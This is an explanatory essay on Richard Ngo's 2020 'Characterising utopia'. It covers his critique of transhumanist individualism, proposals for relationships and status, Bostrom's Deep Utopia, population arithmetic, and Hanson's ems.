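# Richard Ngo's "Characterising utopia": a sketch of a good long-term future

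## What the essay is and the gap it was written to fill

*Characterising utopia* (2020) is an essay by Richard Ngo, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and fiction writer. It lists ways in which a technologically advanced future could be much better than the present, first for individuals, then in their relationships, then for humanity as a whole. It ends with eight kinds of change for which Ngo does not know which direction would be better. Ngo uses "utopia" to mean a possible future far better than today's world, not a community that people could found now.

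Ngo published the essay in January 2020 on his blog, Thinking Complete. He also posted it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of doing good.

### Richard Ngo

Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that he grew up in New Zealand, with some time in Vietnam, and was reading about AI online while still at school. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, then took a master's degree at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning. In January 2020 he was a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The Org, a staff-profile site, lists him there from October 2018 to September 2020. Part of his job was early work on training AI systems from human feedback, then mostly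 with simulated robots in toy environments.

Little of this appears in the essay. It mentions AI as an assistant that might help people stick to their own decisions, and as one kind of mind whose suffering would matter.

After DeepMind, Ngo spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, then joined OpenAI in a role he described to Hsu as that of a futurist. He resigned in November 2024. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he told colleagues that the events of the previous year had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He now works independently. MATS, a research training programme, says he studies how small agents combine into larger ones and how the larger ones then change the values of their parts.

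Ngo also writes fiction, and he still writes about utopia. His first collection, *The Gentle Romance*, came out in December 2025. In the *Book Announcement*, he says the theme connecting its 22 stories is the struggle to hold on to one's identity during radical technological change. One story is set in a simulated utopia that starts to show glitches, which seem designed to stay hidden.

### The opening argument

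Ngo begins by complaining that people who imagine the best possible future, and three groups in particular, tend to pick a few ways in which it could improve and ignore the rest.

Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits of health, lifespan, mind and mood. Ngo writes that their visions of the future focus on traits of individuals, such as their happiness, lifespan and intelligence. He attributes this to the individualism of modern societies, and of transhumanists in particular. But he claims that most people put their relationships first when asked what makes their lives meaningful.

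Surveys support that claim fairly well. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries in 2021 what gave their lives meaning, family came first in 14 of them. But such answers show where people find meaning now, which may not be where their lives have the most room to improve. A woman in constant pain may tell a pollster that her children give her life meaning and still want a cure more than anything else.

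The second group is the writers of social utopias, and Ngo's two examples are novels. In *Walden Two* (1948), by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, about a thousand people live in a rural community whose planners experiment with customs to find which behaviour serves the group best and how to bring people to it. Children learn to bear frustration by being exposed to it in small, planned doses, which one character compares to immunisation. Aldous Huxley's *Island* (1962) is set in Pala, a country whose people combine Western science with Buddhist practice. Each family belongs to a Mutual Adoption Club of fifteen to twenty-five couples, so that a child has many homes to go to. The Palanese give people with a taste for power strenuous physical work, which uses up the urge to dominate without harming anyone.

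Ngo objects that books like these usually overlook what technology could do for the human condition. This is fair in the narrow sense that neither Skinner nor Huxley imagines an escape from ordinary human limits. The people of Pala still fall ill and grow old, and one of the novel's central scenes is a deathbed. Technology isn't absent from either book, though, since Skinner thought of behavioural science as a technology and Huxley's islanders use artificial insemination and a psychedelic drug.

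The third group is utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, usually added up over everyone it affects. Adding up welfare requires a measure of it, such as pleasure minus pain, or the degree to which people get what they want. Critics reply that any such measure leaves out things people care about. The standard example is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user a lifetime of convincing and delightful illusions. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want real friends and achievements as well as pleasant feelings.

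Ngo attributes this third point to critics and refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rather than arguing for it himself. Utilitarians can reply by broadening their measure of welfare to count friendship, knowledge and achievement as parts of it in their own right, so the criticism applies more to narrow measures than to maximising as such. It is still enough for Ngo's purpose, because he only needs a reason to list many goods where others had listed one.

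Transhumanists take technology seriously but say little about social life, while the novelists do the reverse. Measuring welfare may lose the detail of both. Ngo therefore tries to be as comprehensive as he can, covering both technology and relationships. The older visions could be correct as far as they go and still leave this gap.

### Do transhumanists neglect relationships?

The criticism of transhumanism matters most, because Ngo shares most of that movement's hopes and presents relationships as what it has missed. He supports the criticism in a footnote with three pieces of evidence, some stronger than others.

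The first is the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a long introduction to the movement by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ngo cites it as a work with a "conspicuous absence" of relationships and communities. The passage he quotes lists what many transhumanists want to become: far more intelligent than any present genius, immune to disease and ageing, forever young, in control of their own moods and desires, free of petty hatred and irritation, and open to states of consciousness that no human brain can now reach. Bostrom also includes "an increased capacity for pleasure, love, artistic appreciation, and serenity", but here love is a capacity inside one person, and nothing in the passage is about friends, families or communities as things that could themselves get better. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bostrom discusses what kind of society posthumans would live in, but his answer is largely that it is too early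 to know, which fits Ngo's reading.

Ngo represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, with a single line: "It doesn't get any better than fun." The charge is too strong here, because several of the essays Yudkowsky wrote in late 2008 and early 2009 on Fun Theory, his name for the study of what would make a very long and very good life worth living, are about other people. In "Interpersonal Entanglement" he argues that relationships, especially romantic ones, are among the most complex things in human life, and that replacing human partners with perfectly agreeable artificial ones would be a step down. In "Dunbar's Function" he asks how people are affected by comparing themselves with billions of others when their ancestors lived in small bands, which is very close to Ngo's own concern with status. Ngo evidently knew the series, because one entry in his list, "Justified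 expectation of pleasant surprises", shares its title with one of the essays.

His last example is the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in a series of novels that Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Its citizens have everything they need. They live for centuries, change sex at will and release drugs from glands in their own bodies, while immensely capable AIs handle the administration. Ngo calls the Culture "very individualistic", which accurately describes its institutions, since it has hardly any laws and people come and go as they please. But Banks did write about close relationships. *Excession* (1996) centres on a couple who each change sex so that each can carry the other's child, and on the damage they do to one another when one of them is unfaithful. Banks did not imagine a society that had learned how to make relationships go better, which is what Ngo is asking for.

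A transhumanist could also reply that improving individuals may be the way to improve relationships, a reply Ngo does not consider. People who live longer have longer friendships, and people who can control their tempers make easier spouses. Ngo relies on this idea himself when he lists the benefits of long life for friendship. But whether someone has friends also depends on how much free time others have, who lives nearby and what the local customs are, and changing one person's brain won't change those things. A weaker form of the charge therefore holds. Transhumanist writers did discuss relationships, Yudkowsky at some length, but they rarely treated social life as something to redesign.

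### Why a list

The essay is a catalogue of nested bullet points, with no story or social blueprint connecting them. The comparison of its parts below counts every heading and every point beneath it.

| Part | Main headings | Entries in all | Among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lives | 9 | 37 | health, pleasure, virtue, intelligence |
| Relationships with others | 5 | 20 | friendship, family, healthy societies, status |
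| Humanity overall | 6 | 11 | population, coordination, moral progress |
| Contentious changes | 8 | 10 | privacy, connection with nature, self-modification |

The essay opens by objecting to individualism, so it is a little surprising that more than half of the 68 entries in its first three parts concern individual lives. Ngo gives relationships a part of their own, unlike Bostrom in the quoted passage, but adds to the transhumanist picture more than he replaces it.

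The first three parts cover improvements, which are changes that there are straightforward reasons to prefer both to the way things are now and to a move in the opposite direction. Curing disease clearly qualifies. Changes in privacy belong in the last part, because Ngo can imagine a good future with almost no secrets and another in which everyone controls exactly what others may know.

Ngo hesitated for some time before publishing because the essay felt "a little naive" and its claims did not form one coherent narrative. He eventually decided that the lack of a single narrative was right, since he thinks grand narratives are more seductive but also "more likely to totally miss the point". He also cites Holden Karnofsky's finding that people tend to hear any description of a utopia as imposed from above.

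If one entry in the list turns out to be a mistake, a reader can reject it and keep the others, whereas a mistake in a blueprint may ruin the whole plan. But a list can also include things that are incompatible. Ngo hopes that people will keep up traditions for many thousands of years, and also that humanity will branch into ways of life nobody can now imagine. Perhaps both could happen, in different places. Ngo doesn't rank the goods or explain what to give up when two of them conflict, though he does admit that the more freely people differ about how to live, the harder it becomes to bring about the other features of his utopia.

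Ngo wrote much of the essay in the future tense, without a "might" in every sentence, but in a footnote he asks readers to take the descriptions as expressions of "possibility and hope", not as confident predictions. Readers can therefore fairly question whether an end to loneliness is possible or would be good, but saying that it will probably never happen is not a criticism of the essay.

### Richer, but not closer

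Before starting his list, Ngo worries about the whole project because social life may not improve as material life has. He expects the great material progress of the past few centuries to continue, but thinks that in many ways it hinders social progress.

Ngo's mechanism has two parts. The first is that people can be more individualistic as they spend less time obtaining necessities. He doesn't explain why, but a possible reason is that people who buy their food no longer have to stay on good terms with neighbours whose help they once needed at harvest. The second is that people can spend the time that wealth frees up on status competition, in which one person can rise only if another falls. Ngo calls this competition "negative-sum", meaning that the players as a group end up worse off. For example, if ten colleagues each give up their Saturdays to get ahead of the others, they may all lose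 their free time without changing the ranking.

Ngo offers no data for any of this. Ozy Brennan (2026) has since given a historical example in *Blahtopias*, an essay about futures that are disappointing but not terrible. Brennan quotes Clara Collier on the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, where the courtiers lacked nothing. One of them, the memoirist Saint-Simon, spent most of his life in disputes over precedence, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain piece of headgear in front of dukes. The case closely fits Ngo's second branch, but it can't show that leisure alone produces such behaviour, because it is a single court and the king handed out rank to control his courtiers.

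In *Beyond Accumulation and Technical Progress*, the economist Stefano Bartolini reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion for a different reason. He argues that growth erodes goods that used to be free, such as good company. People then work harder to buy private substitutes, and the extra work drives more growth. Ngo fears what people will do with their free time, which they never get in Bartolini's cycle. The two explanations therefore can't both be the main one for the same people at the same time, but either process would make a society richer and lonelier.

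The essay also contains evidence against Ngo's worry. Under freedom from violence, he refers to a "longstanding trend towards less violent and freer societies", which is surely an improvement in how people treat one another. His worry is more convincing if it covers only closeness, meaning how many people one can count on and how well one knows them. He finds it plausible that Westerners are poorer in this respect than they have ever been, and says he does not know how to solve the problem. It bears on the rest of his catalogue because several of the material improvements he goes on to describe, including the end of the need to work, would free people from necessity far more thoroughly than anything has so far.

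## A good life and good relationships

### Fewer harms and more kinds of happiness

Ngo's list for individuals begins with removing harms. He wants medicine to cure diseases and prevent accidents, and he thinks mental illness gets too little attention. He counts ageing as a disease, and treatments that restored youth could postpone death for as long as a person liked. He calls involuntary mortality a "moral outrage", but presumably someone who wanted to die after a thousand years still could.

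Poverty would also disappear. Ngo expects automation to gradually free everyone from having to work for a living, and almost everyone to be incredibly rich by today's standards within centuries. In the long run, people may spend nearly all their time in virtual reality, where possessions appear on demand. They may then move there permanently by uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer instead of a biological brain. He intends the rest of his list to apply in either setting.

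The worst pains are much stronger than the best pleasures and much easier to come by, which Ngo attributes to evolution. He hopes that bioengineering and neuroscience will bring people closer to the philosopher David Pearce's goal of abolishing suffering, though he might keep something like mild pain or frustration for variety. He doesn't mention pain's obvious use as a warning. People who cannot feel pain injure themselves without noticing. Pearce's answer is that a warning only has to feel worse than a person's normal state, so if that state were bliss, a drop to contentment could serve as a warning.

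Ngo thinks the most horrific suffering on Earth today is that of trillions of animals, and he says preventing suffering in any conscious being, including aliens and AIs, is a major priority. He gives the subject a single entry because he chose to write mainly about human lives.

Ngo sees no fundamental reason why the ecstasy of the best day of someone's life couldn't become their baseline mood, with most days well above it. People might also acquire emotions that nobody has yet felt. He gives the example of the ability to enjoy music, which is an accident of evolution but enriches many lives. Future people could design such abilities.

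A strict hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well, could agree with everything so far. But Ngo thinks human beings are more than happiness machines. He wants people to choose their own goals, and to choose ones that are hard but achievable, because success means more after a struggle. A hedonist could accept that reason too, since fulfilment is a pleasant feeling. Ngo departs more clearly from hedonism when he suggests that people could treat their lives as works of art. Some might make their lives dramatic or beautiful even if this made them less happy, and he counts this among the good ways to live. He also does not want people's expectations to lose all touch with reality, however cheerful that would make them. He is undecided about wireheading, which means producing pleasure directly in the mind instead of pursuing other goals, while a strict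 hedonist would have little reason to refuse it.

Virtue is another good that isn't a feeling. Ngo describes it as how people respond to events, and he leaves individuals and societies to decide which virtues matter most, with Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha as possible guides. His example of a virtuous society, given with some irony, is the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*. They are an odd choice for an essay about relationships, because they feel no special fondness for their own foals, and Gulliver comes home after living with them unable to bear the smell of his wife and children.

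Greater intelligence would make possible ideas that no human brain can now understand, just as human brains made possible ideas that chimpanzees can't understand. Ngo also cares about self-control. He pictures the mind as a set of constantly competing modules, whose conflicts lead people to procrastinate or develop addictions they wish they didn't have. Changes to the brain, or a good AI assistant, might let people stick to their decisions. Ngo sides with the desires that a person endorses on reflection. That works well for an alcoholic who wants to stop drinking, but less well for a workaholic who approves of his long hours on reflection and only goes home for dinner on impulse.

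The last individual good is a life that keeps progressing. Ngo (2018) had worked on this idea earlier in *Implementations of immortality*, a post that grew out of a conversation about what would keep people happy through arbitrarily long lives. His friend Julio proposed continual novelty. Ngo replies that almost every game of Go is new, but a player would eventually tire of Go, and later of all board games. He proposes a sense of progress instead. He thinks people should keep hold of their past, expect a future that is better in kind as well as in amount, win more recognition over time and feel that they are growing.

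By 2020 Ngo had developed this idea into the suggestion that a life could have distinct phases, each with its own opportunities and challenges. People would move on when they were ready, perhaps to a phase that people in earlier ones could not understand, just as children do not understand adulthood. Ngo adds that long lives should be very hard to ruin beyond repair, since so much would be at stake.

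### Purpose when nobody needs saving

If disease, poverty and violence have gone, a doctor or an aid worker has little left to do. "Making a difference to others" is the first goal Ngo suggests under self-determination, but he concedes that dramatically improving other people's lives would be much harder in utopia than it is today. He doesn't mention that virtues would also be harder to practise, since people can't show courage without danger or generosity without someone in need.

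Ngo offers several substitutes. People could set goals in order to learn and grow, or give up striving and cultivate peace of mind. They could write, compose or paint. They could spend centuries on one project, or join billions of others in a vast one. They could also still affect one another as friends, lovers and parents, which he treats as the main way of mattering to other people once nobody needs rescuing.

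Four years later, Bostrom devoted a book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), to a more extreme form of the problem. He supposes that humanity safely develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and governs the result well. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and people enter a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", in which nobody needs their efforts for any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) describes this threat as existentialist, whereas Bostrom's earlier work was about existential threats.

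Bostrom thinks losing one's job is the easier half of the problem, because a culture of leisure could teach people to live well without work. The harder half is that leisure activities may become pointless too. People have less reason to exercise if a pill would make them just as fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains. He extends this concern to raising children, and The Independent quotes his suggestion that parents with fully mature technology might slightly harm a child whenever they did some of the parenting themselves.

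Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between deep utopias and the "shallow" ones of most earlier writers, in which scarcity and illness remain but society handles them better. Ngo's sketch mixes the two. His hopes for friendship and local politics would suit a shallow utopia, while uploading and unlimited intelligence belong to a deep one. He wants goals that nobody can achieve instantly, but he also wants technology that would make a great many things instantly achievable, and he does not explain what would keep the goals hard.

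Whether human effort becomes futile once machines can do the work better depends partly on whether the effort is part of the goal. Someone who wants a bridge across a river has no reason to build it by hand if a machine will do it better, but someone who wants to climb Everest does not want a helicopter ride to the top. Bostrom calls aims like the second "artificial purpose", one of five defences he proposes against futility. Others include richer experience, such as an enhanced mind's appreciation of nature or quantum physics, and what he calls sociocultural entanglement, as when someone makes a present by hand because of what it will express to the recipient.

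Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions a related idea from the book, the "gift of purpose", in which a friend can give a person something to do by wanting that person in particular to do it. This supports Ngo's emphasis on relationships by explaining how they might give people purpose. For example, a machine could write a better wedding speech than the bride's brother, but it couldn't replace him if she wants her brother to give the speech.

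That reply doesn't fully work for parenting. A child wants love from its own parents, but it also needs good care, and a machine might provide better care. Ngo thinks that time with children and grandchildren is probably the most meaningful thing for the most people, so this case matters more to him than the loss of work. Machines could do the nursing while parents read the bedtime stories, but the parents would then have less of the necessary work that makes many of them feel needed.

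People play more chess than ever, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. This is some reason to think people could enjoy projects that don't need them. But most chess players also have jobs and families that do need them, and nobody knows whether a whole life of optional projects would satisfy many people for long. Bostrom doesn't settle the question in *Deep Utopia*. In his last lecture in the book, a fictional dean stops him before he can reveal the meaning of life. A reviewer quoted in Robin Hanson's post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that he surveys all the possible answers instead of making specific predictions.

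### What better relationships would require

Ngo observes that people have almost nowhere to learn how to be a good friend, though he thinks this is more valuable than nearly anything taught in class. He imagines a society as successful with relationships as ours has been with science and engineering. *Characterising utopia* mixes proposals people could try now with others that depend on technology that doesn't exist.

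Most of the changes Ngo proposes to relationships need only better norms, teaching or support. He wants to end loneliness by helping everyone find company in which they can flourish, and by supporting those who struggle to make or keep friends. He would like people to be less afraid of vulnerability in love and less anxious about sex. Better education and mental health treatment could reduce jealousy and abuse. Children could get to know many adults besides their parents, and many adults would gain from the children's company, though he is unsure about fully communal upbringing. Societies could reward behaviour that helps everyone and give people a larger say in local decisions.

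A smaller group of the changes Ngo describes would need new technology. If people lived for thousands of years, friends could part for a century knowing that they would meet again. Families would grow too, until each person had what Ngo calls "a whole forest of descendants". If everyone had two children, a person would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation alone, after about three hundred years. Anthropologists often estimate that a person can know around 150 people well, so most of these descendants would be strangers unless minds changed as well.

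Ngo wants minds to change. Speech and gesture carry little information compared with what brain interfaces might allow, and he imagines direct communication that would feel as if another person were finishing your thoughts. Two people might even merge into one, temporarily or permanently. These changes could help people who love each other but can't explain themselves. They could also make relationships worse, since tact depends on keeping some thoughts private.

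Even if most of these goods need no new technology, they can be hard to obtain. Relationships are hard to test by experiment, since nobody can repeat the same marriage. A friendship also needs two willing people, so a society can introduce lonely people to others but can't make anyone like them. Ngo suspects that a lack of shared adversity is one obstacle to deep trust, and his examples of close groups include soldiers who trust each other with their lives. By abolishing war, the first part of his list removes some of the conditions that, by his own account, bring people together. Difficult projects that people choose, such as long expeditions, might replace some of those conditions, although volunteers can usually leave.

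### Can everyone have high status?

Status is the hardest case because rank is relative and, unlike health, can't improve for everyone at once. Ngo thinks people want attractive partners, prestigious jobs and wealth largely to look better than others, and that some simply enjoy crushing their rivals. He would direct aggression into recreational sport, much as Huxley's islanders direct it into heavy physical work. To ease the competition itself, he suggests that people could tie their identities to the communities they care most about, which would give a society many separate scales of success. Where rankings remain, he thinks nobody should be consistently at the bottom of all of them.

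Jeff Kaufman argues for separate scales in *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (2018). A hundred villagers can't each be the highest-ranking person in the village, but every village can rank its own people above outsiders, and so can every club of birdwatchers or folk dancers. Everyone can then be near the top of the ranking that matters to them. Kaufman adds that people also share a general ranking, so even a devoted dancer still looks up to senators and film stars. Status in one group also doesn't simply add to status in another, so a respected dancer has little standing in a room full of programmers.

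Ngo links to *Fragmented status doesn't help*, in which the researcher Katja Grace objects to the economist David Friedman's argument that people can all feel successful because each judges by different values. Grace accepts that this may make the total benefit of status positive, since many people think well of their own group, but argues that a person who rises within a group still pushes someone else in it down. Someone who switches groups in order to excel also displaces the people who were already doing well in the new group.

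Whether more groups would help then depends on what people care about. Suppose a hundred people on one ladder split into ten ladders of ten. The average number of people above each person falls from 49.5 to 4.5, and so does the average number below. This is better for people who mind having others above them, but worse for people who enjoy being above others. If people care about the share of rivals they beat, the average stays at half. Grace suspects that real people care about some mixture of these. The baker of the best rhubarb pie at a state fair, for example, is proud, but not as proud as a president.

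Ngo's proposal looks better when each person takes part in several rankings. Suppose a society ranks everyone on ten skills, and being good at one has no connection with being good at another. Each person then has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being in the top tenth for at least one skill, and about a 0.1% chance of being in the bottom half for all ten. If the same people tend to do well at everything, the first chance falls and the second rises.

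| Connection between the ten rankings | Chance of being in the top tenth of at least one | Chance of being in the bottom half of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two | 40% | 9% |
| All identical | 10% | 50% |

The middle row assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that half of the variation in each comes from a common source, such as energy or good looks. Today's rankings surely have some common source, since money and health help with most things. Unequal prestige hurts people's chances in a similar way. If only three of ten unconnected rankings matter to outsiders, the chance of being in the top tenth of at least one of those three falls to 27%, and the chance of being in the bottom half of all three rises to 12.5%.

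None of this refutes Grace. If a hundred people are ranked in ten ways, each ranking has ten places in its top tenth, so there are a hundred such places, or one per person on average. That is true whether or not the people who do well in one ranking tend to do well in the others. When they don't, more people get a place and fewer people get several. That is still a gain if being despised hurts more than being admired pleases, which seems likely. Total status grows only if people give more weight to the rankings in which they do well. Ngo's first remedy therefore depends less on how many rankings a society has than on whether people can stop caring about the ones in which they do badly.

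For the second remedy, Ngo refers readers to a system he proposed in *Implementations of immortality*, in which society would rank people by age. Older people would receive great respect for being older, some groups would admit only people above a certain age, and strong norms would govern what to do at each stage of life. Ngo likes this because age is the one ranking in which everybody rises, and because people could look forward to "unlocking new content", as in a video game.

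If nobody dies, the system needs a population that never stops growing. Suppose a society starts with 1,000 people and ten children are born each year. A newborn starts at the bottom. After a hundred years she has 1,000 people below her and is in the middle, and after nine hundred years she outranks 90% of the population. The original 1,000 will always be above her, so her relative position improves only while births continue.

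Another drawback, which Ngo concedes, is that age hierarchies tend to hold back social and technological progress. He accepts this because he was looking for a stable culture that keeps people happy. He also worries about enforcement, since some people will always try to subvert the rules, and he suggests separate communities that rebels could join. But anyone who joins one may lose the rank that made the system attractive.

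*Everyone can be high status in utopia*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a stranger remedy. It argues that people compare themselves with those in their own social circle, so a distant emperor doesn't hurt anyone's self-esteem. Artificial beings could then fill the lowest ranks, perhaps ones that lack consciousness or enjoy the role. Ngo's concern for the suffering of AIs would apply to any that were conscious. Admiration from unconscious beings would be worth little, though the post argues that human brains are easy to fool about such things.

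### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people want the competition to end. In *What Hypocrisy Feels Like*, he observes that people readily praise peace, justice and fraternity in the abstract but recoil from descriptions of an actual society that has them. He argues that abstract thinking serves to present an attractive image to others, while thinking about concrete choices is closer to what people really want, which is to rise at other people's expense. In his view, a peaceful society offers them few fights they could win and few injustices to justify fighting.

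He supports this with a study of 87,000 Britons, in which people's income rank predicted their satisfaction with life. Once the researchers controlled for rank, neither a person's own income nor the average income of similar people predicted it. A reader commented on the post that the effect is small, since moving from 40th to 20th place among 200 people goes with a rise in satisfaction of about 1.8%. The study suggests that people care about rank, but it doesn't show that they care about little else or that they want others to lose.

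A simpler explanation of the recoil is that details reveal real drawbacks. A reader who dislikes Ngo's age ranking may just think it unfair to the young. Under Hanson's theory, that complaint would be a cover for ambition, so it is hard to see what complaint could be evidence against the theory. One possible test is to ask people who expect to lose most contests how much they like concrete utopias. If Hanson is right, they should like them more than people who expect to win do.

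Ngo accepts much of this psychology. He too thinks that people seek dominance, and his remedies leave them plenty to compete over. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky quotes Hanson's post and then suggests television programmes that give some idea of a utopia that still has rivalry. In *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*, people care intensely about winning, and almost nothing in the plot depends on poverty or violence. People who want a contest could have one in such a world, but those who want to win a contest that everybody thinks important would have no better odds than today. The age ranking would bore them, because they would rise in it by waiting rather than by winning.

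Ngo's utopia could more reliably reduce the harm of losing. Low rank today often brings worse housing and medical care, and Kaufman notes that researchers who link status to health have trouble separating those effects from the effect of feeling inferior. Universal wealth and medicine would remove the material disadvantages. The remaining rivalry would be over things that no economy can produce in quantity. For example, two rivals could not both have the undivided love of the same person, however many new rankings were created.

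## Humanity as a whole and the choices Ngo leaves open

### Goods for humanity

The third part of *Characterising utopia* is about humanity as a whole. Groups compete for land, power and numbers much as individuals compete for rank, and a large part of the argument depends on whether groups can learn to cooperate.

Ngo would like the future to contain uncountable trillions of people, provided their lives are worth living. He wants politics to be transparent, accountable and responsive, so that humanity can set its own direction. He also wants war to end. He observes that some war will be humanity's last in any case, and he hopes it will be the last for the right reason, presumably because people have stopped fighting rather than died out.

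Science would eventually explain the basic constituents of nature as well as complicated things such as minds and societies. Ngo also hopes for moral progress, both in understanding ethics and in acting on it. He can't predict much about what that progress will involve, but he thinks it should lead to a utopia open to everyone. Each person would have certain basic rights, such as the ability to take part in the major institutions of civil society, and here he refers to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

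Over many millennia, people would try new ways of life, and they might split into several species or create new ones for company. Humanity would settle this galaxy and others, and use energy that now goes to waste. According to current physics, usable energy will run out in the very distant future, so Ngo hopes humanity would design even its own ending wisely.

Ngo warns that there are reasons to distrust judgements on this scale, such as scope insensitivity, where people's feelings about a problem hardly change with its size. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If this is a mistake, a trillion happy people matter far more than they seem to, so the warning strengthens Ngo's case for a large population.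 It does not support the well-designed ending in the same way, since that appeals to people mainly as the close of a good story.

### More people or richer people

Ngo writes that "the more people living worthwhile lives, the better", but he doesn't argue for this claim. Some philosophers disagree with it, because they think that making people happy is good but that creating additional happy people is not good in itself. Ngo also says that most people's moral intuitions count against a Malthusian future, in which population grows faster than wealth until most people have barely enough to live on.

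Suppose wealth grows by 2% a year and population by 3%. After 100 years there is 7.24 times as much wealth but 19.22 times as many people, so wealth per person has fallen to about 38% of its starting level.

Whether the world has become worse depends on how one counts. Suppose also that people start with ten times what they need to survive, that a life at bare subsistence has zero welfare, and that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to their welfare. The table shows population and total welfare as multiples of their starting values.

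| Year | Population | Wealth per head (subsistence = 1) | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 19 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 200 | 369 | 1.4 | 56 |
| 236 | 1,071 | 1.0 | 0 |

Someone who adds up welfare would approve of the first two centuries, even though everybody was getting poorer, and would object only near the end. Someone who cares about how well each life goes would object from the first year. Ngo has some sympathy with both views, and he doesn't say when an extra person stops being worth what the others give up.

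Nothing like this is happening now. World population grows by less than 1% a year, and people in richer countries tend to have fewer children. But a small group with large families could eventually change that, even if everyone else showed restraint. Suppose 99% of people belong to groups that grow by 1% a year, the other 1% belong to a group that grows by 5%, and children follow their parents' habits. The fast-growing group would make up half the population after about 118 years.

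Settling space would only postpone the problem. Even if settlers travel at close to the speed of light, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so doubling the time gives them eight times the room. A population that keeps growing by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so it would eventually outgrow that room.

Many of the other good things Ngo describes therefore depend on coordination. A country that disarms alone may be conquered, and a country that gives its workers generous rights may lose business to one that doesn't. The universal wealth he expects within centuries will last only if something keeps population from catching up with it. But a limit on births would have to apply even to the people who least want it, including any who leave for another star. An authority strong enough to enforce the limit could also abuse its power. Ngo asks for accountable government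 at every level, but he doesn't describe one that could enforce such a limit safely.

### Changes with no obvious direction

The last part of the essay discusses changes where Ngo doesn't know which direction would be best, starting with privacy. People have become more open over the past few centuries, but they have also come to value privacy more as a right. A society with very few secrets would find cooperation easier, since nobody could secretly prepare for war. Ngo also imagines people having complete control over what others know about them, including their appearance and name. This would protect people with unpopular opinions, but voters would find it hard to hold officials to account if they didn't know who the officials were.

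Many people value a connection with nature, but transhumanists generally want to improve on it. Ngo suggests creating new ecosystems, more peaceful and beautiful than any on Earth, but he doesn't know how well they would match what people now mean by nature. His concern for animals is a reason to rebuild nature thoroughly, because wild animals starve and eat one another. However, someone who loves wilderness might find a forest where this never happened artificial.

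Ngo expects people in utopia to still have social roles, which might be as binding as today's but open to choice. He hesitates to call this an improvement because the new roles might look bizarre to us, as the ranks of historical societies already do. He suggests that our version of romance could also become antiquated. If it did, people would no longer practise part of what he hopes for from love.

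Many older utopias had everyone live in the same way and for the same purpose, whereas people in Banks's Culture live however they like. Ngo leans towards freedom, partly, he admits, because of the time he lives in. Unity requires a society to enforce its norms, for example by ostracising people who disobey, while freedom makes it harder to agree on anything that binds everyone, such as a limit on population.

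### Copying and redesigning people

The parts of one brain exchange far more information with each other than separate brains do, which Ngo calls a relic of evolution. Technology could change this, and he lists links between minds among the good things relationships could offer, but he doesn't know how far people should go in linking their minds. They might all merge into larger minds, or they might value their individuality even more than now because each individual would last so much longer.

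Copying people would complicate political equality. Ngo wants each person's vote to have as much weight as anyone else's. Suppose one of a town's 1,000 voters makes a thousand copies of herself the night before an election. If every copy has a vote, she and her copies can outvote everyone else. Making them share one vote might seem fair the next morning, but it would seem unfair fifty years later, when they have different jobs, friends and opinions. Merging people causes the opposite problem, since two people who became one might lose a vote.

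Copying would also remove the usual limit on how fast population can grow. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) explores this possibility in a future economy of "ems", human minds that run on computers. As Scott Alexander explains in his *Book Review* of it, a company that needs a thousand programmers could copy the best one a thousand times, so wages would fall to the cost of renting the hardware that an em runs on. Hanson thinks the economy might double every year, month, week or even day, but most ems would still live at subsistence because their numbers could grow just as fast.

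An employer could also let one em take a holiday, make a thousand copies of it every morning and delete them at the end of the day's work. Each copy would remember a life of constant holidays. Ngo calls involuntary mortality a "moral outrage", but it is unclear whether deleting a copy would count as a death. Hanson expects many ems not to mind being deleted, since the ones who don't mind are the ones who will volunteer to be copied. Ngo uses the idea in "Lentando", a story in his 2025 collection *The Gentle Romance*, in which a consultant pieces together a dangerous secret from her deleted selves.

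Ngo writes that self-modification could, at its best, make people who they always wanted to be. At its worst, people might feel pushed to remove the traits that make them human. He originally attributed this idea to *The Age of Em*. Hanson replied on LessWrong that some people claim such things might happen in an age of ems, but that he isn't one of them. He couldn't rule it out in the long run, but it didn't seem at all likely to him in the short run. Ngo apologised and changed the reference to a post by Alexander, probably his review of the book, where he predicts that Hanson's world would develop this way.

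Hanson does expect some changes to minds. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson suggests that ems may suppress their sexuality, because sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. They therefore disagree mainly about how far such changes would go. Alexander thinks that simulated stimulants could keep workers from ever losing focus, and that bosses who controlled the reward centres of their workers' brains could make them want nothing except work. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because if employers copy whichever workers get the most done, the workers who accept the changes will soon outnumber those who refuse.

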